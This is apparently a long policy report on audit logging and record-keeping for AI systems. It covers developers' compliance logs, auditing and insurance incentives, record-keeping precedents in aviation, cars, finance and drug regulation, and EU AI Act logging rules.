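The Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration met the deadline for cyber event logging standards. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited internal work begun before the memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. The agencies GAO surveyed blamed their difficulties on a lack of staff, technical problems with logging, and limits on sharing threat information. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging rules, and all 19 recommendations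 were still open in May 2026.

The tier 0 figure may exaggerate the problem, since an agency could log a great deal and still miss one requirement for tier 1. On May 22, 2026, the budget office rescinded M-21-31 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The new memorandum says that M-21-31 improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that the data had become expensive to maintain and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

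Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum is not entirely consistent about this, because the highest level its timetable requires on the five-level grading scale only requires logs to be searchable for three months. That level also requires agencies to hash their logs regularly.

These rules also cover systems that outside companies run for an agency, so they give some suppliers a reason to provide logs. They do little for AI records specifically, because the minimum list of what to log doesn't mention prompts or model outputs. The list includes who performed an operation, which network address they used and which data they accessed, changed or destroyed.

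Most federal agencies failed to comply with M-21-31, even though they had written orders, a deadline and an outside auditor. This should lower expectations of what customers can achieve. Making a log free removes the licence fee, but customers still need people who can use it. However, a shorter list of more useful logs might have worked better, as the State Department's success with a single log suggests.

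### The audit logs that AI developers sell

AI developers now offer audit logs to business customers, and they provide the fullest ones with their larger plans. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a service that lets a customer's security and legal teams retrieve records. Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can get chats, files and transcripts of sessions with agents such as Claude Code, which writes software. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts contain the user's prompts, the replies, and the tool calls and their results. OpenAI has a similar service for its Enterprise and Edu (education) customers. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* introduced log files that the company describes as "immutable", meaning that nobody can change them once they are written.

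| Customer | What the service provides | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Activity feed, chats, files and agent transcripts | Transcripts from users' own computers omit the model's extended thinking |
| Company using only Anthropic's developer platform | Activity feed | No prompts or replies |
| Claude for Government | Feed of administrative events, such as sign-ins and new keys | The feed does not cover conversations |
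| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversation, administrator, sign-in and coding logs | Log files go back 30 days |

The second row matters most for accidents. Suppose the advisory firm in the earlier incident had built its assistant on Anthropic's developer platform. When the Compliance API became available there, it did not log requests to a model or the model's answers, according to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026). The firm could find out who had created an access key or changed a setting, but it would need its own logs to find out what the assistant had told clients. Claude Enterprise customers can't retrieve their developer-platform conversations through the API either, because the only content it covers is from Anthropic's own apps.

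When a customer turns on logging also matters, as it did for Microsoft's customers. Anthropic keeps the activity feed for six years, but its *Query the Activity Feed* warns that recording starts only when the customer first switches the service on. Anthropic's *Visibility* says the same is true of transcripts from employees' own computers. A company that switches it on after an accident may therefore have no records from the week of the accident.

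OpenAI's log files have a different time limit. Fivetran's software for copying data can fetch only the last 30 days of logs, according to the company's documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, so a customer that wants to keep records for longer has to save copies regularly.

Customers can also lose records by buying the same model through another company. When Anthropic extended its Compliance API to agent sessions, the test version excluded sessions run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The announcement lists user identities, session numbers and timestamps among the details included with each transcript, but not the exact model version.

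Customers set how long Anthropic keeps their chats, and anyone with the right key can delete them immediately and permanently, as Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains. This helps a company honour privacy requests, but it would also help one destroy evidence. The activity feed records each use of the service and the key involved, so a deletion should leave some trace.

Most of these features help customers supervise their own staff. A bank may need to know whether an employee pasted client data into a chatbot, and it may have to produce the chat in a lawsuit. It has less use for the developer's change log until something goes wrong. Customer demand has therefore produced good records of what employees did with an AI system, but much less detailed records of why the system behaved as it did.

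Anthropic's Access Transparency is a partial exception because it concerns the developer's own conduct. Enrolled customers can see when Anthropic's staff viewed their content, which department they were from and why they viewed it. In an example in Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each event has a numbered place in a "transparency log", a term that usually refers to a tamper-evident design. This is close to what the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted from cloud companies. But customers also press developers to keep less data, and the same businesses that buy audit logs may insist on zero data retention.

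### How audits could reward careful developers

An auditor could inspect internal records that customers can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. The auditors would have access to confidential material, including details of training, governance records and interviews with staff.

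The economic argument for audits is about adverse selection, the "lemons" problem that Akerlof described in used cars. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a responsible one while spending less. If an audit reveals the difference, customers can pay the responsible developer more, and government agencies can require an audit before they buy. The audit may also help customers show in court that they took reasonable care in choosing the product.

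Audits give developers a reason to keep good records only if they are accurate enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all developers keep good records, at a cost of $3 million each, and that customers would pay $5 million more for a product if they were sure of its records. An audit costs $1 million. If the audit never makes a mistake, a developer with good records gains $1 million (5 − 3 − 1), so keeping them is profitable.

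Now suppose that the auditor passes half of the careless developers who apply. Out of 100 developers, 50 careful and 25 careless would pass, so a certificate would mean only a two-in-three chance of good records. Customers would pay about 3.3 for it, and a careful developer would lose 0.7. A careless one would gain about 0.7 on average by paying for the audit. Careful developers would then have a reason to stop keeping good records, and the certificate would soon be worth even less.

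Brundage and colleagues address this by proposing four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

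Unlike a court, an auditor can check a developer's records before anything has gone wrong. In the earlier model, a penalty enforced through yearly inspections could make a developer keep full records even if it were only about a tenth as large as one that applied only after an incident. Losing a few large contracts over a failed audit could have the same effect as that smaller penalty.

Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the proposal. If audits are voluntary and only responsible developers pay for them, those developers bear an extra cost while the public remains exposed to developers who skip them. Audits can give customers better information, but this helps only if enough customers act on it.

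### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers, one of them Anthropic, gave outside assessors unusually deep access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

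OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessors with an employee's access could learn things about record-keeping that a survey of public documents cannot establish. They could ask for the change log of a particular model, pick a date and check whether the logs from that date still exist, or try to alter an entry and see whether anyone notices. They may not spend time on this, since such assessors usually concentrate on what a model can do and how it behaves. The arrangements for this access are also only weeks old.

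The assessors also depend on the developers' consent. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in a bank whether or not it wants them there. An AI developer that invited its assessors can presumably let the agreement lapse, although doing so after a critical report would look bad.

### The developer chooses and pays

The most serious objection to private auditing is that the company being audited usually hires the auditor. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to proposals for governments to license private organisations to certify AI developers. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, competition can favour whichever certifier is easiest to satisfy. Supporters of the proposals argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will keep their standards up to date. Connecticut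 has already approved a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the objection. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a system that assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a common fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of an AI developer's records, so a dishonest AI auditor might be harder to catch.

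Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping around, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors and for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the outcome because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose.

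### What insurers can and can't do

The Institute for Law and AI would rather require AI developers to buy liability insurance than rely on auditors. Insurers have a financial reason to examine a company carefully because they have to pay the claims if they approve a dangerous one, whereas an auditor who makes the same mistake may lose some reputation.

Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether, because the risks are new, hard to measure and possibly catastrophic. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Other companies have begun to sell specialised cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by an AI tool performing worse than expected. Without records of the tool's earlier performance,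 a customer would struggle to prove that it had got worse.

At least one certification scheme linked to insurance, AIUC-1, requires companies to log what a system does and produces so that someone can investigate an incident. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of Brundage's co-authors, launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. The requirement creates an incentive only for companies that want the certificate, and a general duty to log may not specify how complete the logs must be.

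It is harder to establish whether good logs make insurance cheaper. Insurers usually negotiate the price of specialised cover privately, and a discount for a certificate would not show how much the logs alone had contributed. The earlier model suggests that good logs might not earn a discount. If an insurer covered all the incident costs in that model, full records would add $5 million more to its liability per incident than they saved in diagnosis and legal defence. The insurer would therefore expect to pay $500,000 a year more for a developer that kept full records, and should charge that developer more if it considered only those costs.

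An insurer with many clients could also benefit in ways that a single developer can't. If one client's logs revealed a new kind of attack, the insurer could warn the others and pay fewer claims. Full records cost the developer $2 million a year more than they return in everyday benefits, so the insurer would have to offer a discount of at least that much. Including the extra $500,000, it would need to gain $2.5 million a year from what it learned, or $25 million per incident. The records are worth $60 million per incident to outsiders, so an insurer that covered much of the industry might gain enough, but one with only a handful of AI clients almost certainly would not.

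Insurers of deployers have a stronger reason to want logs. An insurer that pays the advisory firm's clients can usually try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the firm's logs prove that the developer's model was at fault, the insurer could recover the whole claim. The developer's insurer may prefer that no such proof exists.

Compulsory insurance is limited in what it can achieve by itself, because an insurer pays only for harm that somebody can prove and so shares the developer's interest in the absence of damaging records. But an insurer can create a strong incentive to keep logs by making them a condition of cover. Under the earlier model, a developer that expected to lose a payout of more than $25 million because its logs were missing would find it worthwhile to keep them. However, developers would avoid a policy with this condition if they could buy one without it.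 And if an insurer refused to pay because a small developer had no logs, the victims might get nothing.

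## Record-keeping rules in aviation, cars, finance and medicine

Customers, auditors and insurers can put pressure only on companies that choose to deal with them. In several older fields, governments have made whole industries keep records, usually against resistance. Airlines objected to the cost of flight recorders, pilots objected to cockpit microphones, and bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp. Carmakers are the exception, since nearly all of them installed crash recorders without a US rule requiring it.

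### How flight recorders became compulsory

The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, first required flight recorders after a series of crashes in the early 1940s. Grossi (2006) explains in *Aviation Recorder Overview* that wartime shortages left airlines with no suitable device to buy. The Board postponed the deadline three times and dropped the rule in 1944. It issued another in 1947 but dropped it a year later because there was still no suitable recorder.

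The third attempt to require flight recorders succeeded, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) summarises the argument over it. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about 25% of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents said the true share was very small and that scheduled airlines would have to spend about $9 million over five years. They also argued for waiting because two earlier rules had failed.

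The Board compromised by covering only large planes certified to fly above 25,000 feet, mainly the jets that were about to enter service. It agreed that recorders would cost too much for small, older planes, which investigators already understood well. A recorder would add little to the high price of a jet, and jets would fly in conditions that were poorly understood in civil aviation. From July 1958, planes covered by the rule had to record time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration.

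Early flight recorders scratched lines into metal foil that moved six inches an hour. The last minute of a flight took up only a tenth of an inch, so investigators read it through a microscope. Many airlines mounted the recorders near the cockpit or the wheels, where crashes often destroyed them. In the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety rules, made airlines move the recorders toward the tail and required them to survive ten times as much shock as before.

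Requiring aircraft to carry flight recorders did not guarantee usable records. The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* reports that in accident and incident files from 1983 to 1986, 37 foil recorders, or 48%, had at least one faulty measurement before the event. Airlines had complied with the rule, but apparently nobody checked the recorders well enough to notice the faults.

For 30 years, accident investigators asked for flight recorders that captured more data. According to Grossi, the FAA repeatedly refused because of the cost and acted only after a series of prominent crashes in the early 1980s. Even then, many older aircraft designs had to record only a few measurements.

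In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder tracked six measurements, and Norris reported four years later that they gave no clue to the cause. In 1994 a USAir 737 with similar equipment crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132 people. Investigators eventually attributed both crashes to a fault that could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. If the first plane had recorded the positions of its pedals and rudder, investigators might have found the fault before the second crash.

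The Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Require Airlines to Update Data Recorders* reported that the White House budget office held up new rules for flight data recorders for months because the airline industry strongly opposed them. The FAA issued the rules in 1997, and they require planes built since August 2002 to record 88 measurements.

### Who may listen to the pilots

Pilots had a different objection to cockpit voice recorders, which became compulsory in 1966 and 1967. In 1963 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, warned that employers and the FAA would use the recordings against pilots, and it asked for a rule limiting them to accident investigation (ALPA, *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted*, 2004). The FAA promised not to use them in its own enforcement cases. But it said it could not bind the courts, according to testimony at a National Transportation Safety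 Board hearing (NTSB, 2004).

Delta flight 1141 crashed in Dallas in 1988, killing 14 people, and a television news programme later played the cockpit tape. Pilots were furious, and in 1990 Congress strengthened its 1982 limits on disclosing cockpit recordings. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit normally cannot obtain a cockpit recording through discovery. A judge may allow it only after listening to the recording in private and finding that the party needs it for a fair trial and that the available transcripts are not enough. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

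The NTSB's accident reports are also inadmissible in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. The law reduces the legal risk a recording creates while preserving the recording itself. The law's limits on discovery cover only voice and video, so they don't protect an airline from having to hand over altitude and speed data that might prove its plane was at fault.

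The limits also do not protect pilots from prosecution, discipline by their employers or publication of the recordings abroad. IFALPA, an international pilots' federation, wants every airliner to keep a button that lets the crew erase the voice recording.

The broadcast may have later deprived investigators of cockpit video. The NTSB recommended cockpit cameras in 2000. The Daily Herald's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras* reports that pilots opposed them partly because officials had broken similar promises about the voice recorder. ALPA also argued that video could mislead, since in the USAir crash it might have shown the pilot's foot on the pedal without revealing that the rudder had reversed.

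Most airliners have no cockpit camera, as The Air Current pointed out after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. The fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" just after takeoff, and on the voice recording one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel. A camera might have shown whether either pilot touched the switches.

### From two hours of audio to 25

Cockpit voice recorders run in a loop, and until recently US rules required them to keep only the last two hours. That is enough when a crash cuts the power, but after a near miss the plane may keep flying while the recorder overwrites the evidence. In July 2017, an Air Canada flight in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recording had been overwritten. The next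 year, the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The Boeing 737 landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Under the airline's manual, the crew was supposed to cut power to the voice recorder after such an event, but nobody did so in time, and the recorder overwrote the audio from the flight.

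The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that, without the lost audio, investigators could not tell whether anything besides noise had kept the captain and a flight attendant from reaching each other over the interphone. They could still determine that the door plug blew out because four bolts were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory.

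Boeing required its workers to create a "removal record" whenever they opened a door plug, so that someone would inspect it afterwards. In one case, nobody created the record or inspected the bolts, and no one the investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. Boeing had struggled with compliance for at least ten years, and the NTSB found that the FAA's audits were too weak to detect the pattern.

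The Alaska flight was one of 22 investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that the NTSB lists as harmed by overwritten audio. Europe already required 25-hour recorders on large planes built since 2021. In 2024 Congress required them on new US airliners from May 2025 and on existing ones by May 2030. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the requirement to many smaller new planes.

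The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, or about $6.6 million a year for all new planes. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 planes already flying would cost about $582 million in equipment, so waiting to extend the recording time has made it much more expensive. Pilots' groups again raised privacy concerns. The FAA answered that it is still barred from using recordings to punish pilots and that it has no authority over what airlines do with their own recordings.

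The FAA expects more audio to lead to better safety recommendations but does not claim to be certain. US transport officials value preventing a death at $13 million to $14 million, so the rule would cover its cost if it prevented one death about every two years. That seems plausible, though nobody has shown that the rule would do it.

### Tracing a requirement to code and a test

Developers of aviation software keep records that link the software's requirements to its code and tests, because a flight recorder cannot show why the software behaved as it did. The main standard is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as a way to show that software meets its safety rules. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the standard sorts software by the worst effect a fault could have. Level A software has to meet the strictest objectives, and Level E software has none.

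Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*, from a company that sells tracing tools, describes the chain of links. An invented warning system might have these:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement S4 | Warn the pilots if the plane is below 500 feet with its landing gear up |
| High-level software requirement H9 | Turn on the warning within one second when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down |
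| Low-level requirement L21 | Check height ten times a second, and set the warning after three low readings in a row |
| Source code | The function that makes this check, labelled L21 |
| Test T35 | Enter 490 feet with the gear up, and expect a warning within one second |
| Test T36 | Enter 510 feet with the gear up, and expect no warning |

An engineer can follow the links down the table to find a requirement that nobody has coded or tested, or up the table to find code that nobody asked for. If someone changes 500 to 400 in the code, the links show which tests to repeat, and T35 will fail. If a plane later lands with its gear up and no warning, an investigator can check whether the requirement was wrong, the code didn't follow it or the tests missed the fault.

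Good tracing cannot fix a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software behaved largely as its designers had specified.

It is also hard to show that the standard makes flying safer. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, say that there is little compelling evidence that such standards work overall. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but that could be because careful developers both write safe software and follow the standards. The effect of flight recorders is similarly hard to isolate, because engines, training and air traffic control were improving as air travel became safer.

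### Why carmakers recorded crashes without being told to

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data about a car before and during a crash. It grew out of the computer that fires the airbags, which has to measure deceleration anyway, so saving the measurements takes only a little extra memory. The manufacturer can use the data to check whether the airbags fired correctly and to defend itself against drivers who blame the car.

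Toyota benefited from these records in 2010, when many drivers claimed that its cars had accelerated by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, read the recorders from 58 crashed cars. In 35 of the crashes, the driver had not braked at all, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong pedal.

In 2006 NHTSA chose to regulate event data recorders in cars without requiring them. Its rule, 49 CFR Part 563, applies to recorder-equipped light vehicles built since September 2012. It specifies 15 basic data items, including speed, braking and seat-belt use, along with their format and how well the data must survive a crash. The maker must also ensure that investigators can buy a tool to read the data. In early 2010, Toyota reportedly had only one laptop in the United States that could read its recorders.

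NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) explains why the agency dropped its plan to require recorders in new light vehicles. By 2010 about 92% of these vehicles had some recording ability, and in 2012 NHTSA proposed the mandate because it expected the other 8% to remain without it. But by 2017, 99.6% had recorders that met Part 563. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in February 2019 because a mandate would have achieved almost nothing.

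Most of the more than 1,000 comments on the proposal raised privacy concerns. NHTSA replied that Part 563 does not require a recorder to track location or to record continuously. A 2015 law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee and restricts other people's access to it.

Consumer advocate Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety had a better objection, telling Insurance Journal (2019) that new safety technology was increasing the need for uniform crash data. Carmakers had voluntarily installed a cheap recorder that often helped them, but this did not mean they would record everything an investigator needed. For example, Part 563 did not list the camera snapshot that Tesla said it could not find after the Florida crash.

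Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to reconsider how long the recorders should run. In December 2024 the agency increased the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and the rate from two readings a second to ten. A year later, NHTSA (2025) proposed to phase in the change between September 2028 and September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

The EU has required a recorder in new models of cars and vans since July 2022, and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The requirement extends to trucks and buses between 2026 and 2029. The driver cannot switch the recorder off, and it may not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner. National authorities may use the data only to research and analyse accidents, including for approving new models. These limits on the data protect drivers well, but anonymity makes it less useful to a victim who needs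 to prove what a particular car did.

Some evidence suggests that recording makes drivers more careful. In a 2000 study, the Dutch researchers Wouters and Bos compared company fleets with and without recorders and estimated that recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. Those drivers knew their employers could look at the data. A private motorist who has forgotten about the recorder would probably drive much as before.

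### Finance punishes the missing record itself

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to keep copies of their business communications for at least three years. From 1997, brokers that stored records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since January 2023, they have also been allowed to use ordinary storage with an audit trail that records every change and deletion, who made it and when. The trail must allow an examiner to recreate the original record.

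Prosecutors have used these records against banks. In 2015 several of the world's largest banks pleaded guilty to rigging currency markets, and the evidence included messages from a chat room whose members called it "The Cartel". After that, dishonest traders had a reason to avoid their bank's recorded systems. Many honest employees avoided them too, probably because their clients preferred to text.

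JPMorgan's brokerage business admitted in December 2021 that its staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email for nearly three years, and that it had not kept the messages. The staff included managers whose job was to enforce the record-keeping rule. JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Failing to keep the messages was itself a violation, so the SEC did not need to show that they concealed any fraud. The firm also acknowledged that the missing messages had deprived investigators of evidence in other cases.

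In September 2022 the two agencies fined a group of large banks and brokers more than $1.8 billion in total for the same failure. By late 2024 the SEC alone had collected over $2 billion from more than 100 firms. The SEC treated firms that reported themselves more leniently, and one of them, the investment bank Qatalyst Partners, paid no penalty.

The fines led banks to buy software to archive text messages, and Morgan Stanley reportedly docked some employees more than $1 million. Nobody knows whether the missing messages hid much wrongdoing or whether there is less wrongdoing now. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, two of the SEC's five commissioners, objected in 2024 that even a firm making a serious effort could not capture every message.

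### The price of recording every trade

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish a full explanation of this "flash crash", partly because the data was scattered across many markets. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database tracks each order for US shares and options from when a customer places it, through every change and transfer, until someone fills or cancels it. It takes in hundreds of billions of entries on a busy day.

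When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central system to cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run. The budget for 2024 was about $250 million. Brokers also have to pay for their own reporting systems.

The exchanges and the brokers then disagreed over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the formula because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

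Privacy was the other complaint, because a single database of every investor's trades would be a tempting target for hackers. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Investigators can still track a customer's trades using a code and ask the broker who the customer is.

SEC staff used the database for their 2021 report on the wild trading in GameStop shares, so it is useful for reconstructing events. It is harder to say whether it is worth five times its expected price. The formula also gave the exchanges that ran the system little reason to control costs, because they could pass them on.

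### Audit trails for drugs and patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11 in 1997, after drug companies asked how they could replace paper records with electronic ones. The rule covers records that the FDA's other rules require, such as a factory's test results. The software must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier value. For example, if a technician replaces a failing purity result of 94% with 99%, an inspector should be able to see both numbers, the time of the change and the user who made it. The company must keep the trail for as long as the record.

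Companies complained that complying with the FDA's Part 11 was expensive and discouraged them from adopting new technology. In 2003 the FDA narrowed its interpretation of Part 11 and said it would generally not enforce the audit-trail requirement, though its other rules on accurate records still applied.

An audit trail achieves little if nobody reads it. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had passed several inspections before 2005, when FDA staff compared its paper reports with the underlying electronic data and found that employees had altered failing test results. The company recalled its entire product line and went bankrupt within months. The earlier inspectors could have found the same evidence if they had checked the electronic data.

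Patient records in clinics come under different rules, and the government changed incentives there mainly by paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. It gave them more than $30 billion under a 2009 law, provided that the software had passed a certification test. The test required, among other things, that the software keep an audit log of what users did.

In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest sellers of this software, agreed with three of its founders to pay about $155 million to settle claims by the Justice Department. The government alleged that:

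- the audit log did not accurately record users' actions
- the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for dangerous drug combinations
- the company had cheated on the certification test by programming in only the 16 drug codes that the testers would use
- it had paid customers to recommend the product.

The company did not admit wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid a long lawsuit. The settlement covered all the claims together, so no one can tell how much of it was for the audit log.

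In a clinic, a false log is worse than no log, because a doctor or a court may rely on it to establish who changed a prescription. The certification test had not exposed the problem. Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked with the software for New York City, noticed faults, sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. The company also had to let an independent organisation monitor its software's quality for five years. The government could recover so much because it had paid for certified products and so had a claim against a seller whose certificate was false.

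### Five features compared

These rules differ in whether they set the record's format, give the record to an independent investigator, limit its other uses, require routine inspections and penalize missing records.

| Field | Fixed format | Independent investigator | Limits on use | Routine inspection | Penalty for absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes | Yes, the NTSB | Strong for voices, weak for flight data | Yes, with gaps | The plane may be grounded |
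| Cars, US | Yes, if the maker installs a recorder | Only for a few crashes | Access mostly needs the owner's consent | Little | None |
| Cars, EU | Yes | Varies by country | Accident research and analysis only | Before a model goes on sale | The maker cannot sell the model |
| Finance | Yes for trades, looser for messages | No, the regulator also punishes | Few | Yes | Large fines |
| Drug records | Required contents, but no single file format | No, the regulator also punishes | Few | Yes | Warnings, import bans or prosecution |
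| Clinic software | Partly, through certification | No | Patient privacy law | Mostly at certification | Loss of certification, or liability for a false certificate |

Aviation comes closest to having all five, and pilots and airlines probably cooperate largely because its investigators are independent. The NTSB's job is to prevent future accidents, and it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The drawback is that it spent more than seven years asking for longer voice recordings before the FAA issued its rule.

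In finance, by contrast, the organisation that reads the messages can also fine the firm. Firms still keep the records because inspections and penalties make it costly not to, as the earlier model predicts.

Limits on use seem to matter most when a record contains what people said. Pilots objected far less to recording dozens of extra measurements of the plane than to having a microphone or camera in the cockpit. A fixed format also helps, because it commits the regulator to collecting certain things and not others. NHTSA could reassure worried drivers only because Part 563 listed what a recorder had to capture.

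The legal duty to record is weakest for US cars, yet almost all of them have recorders, probably because the recorders were cheap and useful to the carmakers that installed them. Ordinary debugging logs are also cheap and useful to the AI developers that keep them. The long-term, complete records that investigators want are more like the flight recorders of the 1950s, which airlines had to buy mainly for someone else's benefit.

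### Where AI is different

A car's computer saves its data when a crash causes a sudden deceleration or fires an airbag. An AI system that gives bad financial advice produces no such signal. The advice assistant steered clients for weeks, so a 25-hour recording loop would have been as useless as a two-hour one. An AI developer has to keep records for longer, or get much better at detecting harm as it happens.

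The amount of data also differs. Under the original Part 563, a recorder takes about ten speed readings before a crash, whereas the agent in the earlier cost example produced 73 terabytes of logs a year. The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that an industry can record events at a very large scale, but an order to buy 100 shares fits into a few standard fields. Conversations don't fit into such fields, and software can't search millions of them for bad advice as easily as it can search for a price.

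Chatbot conversations are also more private than anything these other industries routinely record in full. A cockpit voice recorder captures professionals at work and soon erases what they said, and they have a union to negotiate for them, which most chatbot users do not. A developer could adopt aviation's rules on sealing and discovery, but it would be protecting hundreds of millions of users, many of whom don't know that someone might want their records as evidence.

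DO-178C assumes that engineers can link each requirement to particular lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, and developers cannot link a requirement such as "do not recommend fraudulent products" to a particular group of them. They can link it to training data and to tests, but those links would not show which tests an update might have affected. Developers would therefore have to rerun all the tests after every update, and models change frequently.

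The second problem is that rules are made slowly. The recommendation for 25-hour voice recorders dates from October 2018, a few months after OpenAI released its first GPT model, and the FAA published its final rule in February 2026. In 2015 Congress asked for a review of crash recorders, and under the current proposal the last carmakers would comply in 2032. Aircraft and cars stay in service for decades, so a slow rule eventually reaches most of them. But an AI developer may replace a model within a year, so a rule that named the exact fields to record could be out of date before it took effect.

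## Logging duties in AI law and technical standards

Lawmakers have mostly avoided specifying the exact fields that AI systems must log. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it leaves most of the contents to technical standards that are still drafts. California, New York and China require other kinds of records. Many AI systems, including most agents, fall outside the EU's logging duties.

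### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has changed it so much that the developer's original compliance check no longer holds
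- helping the developer monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 specifies fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for known faces in a crowd. Its log must contain the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. But if the software misses someone it should have recognised, the log need not contain the picture.

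Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to keep any logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national laws, including data protection law, can change the period, and banks keep the logs under financial rules.

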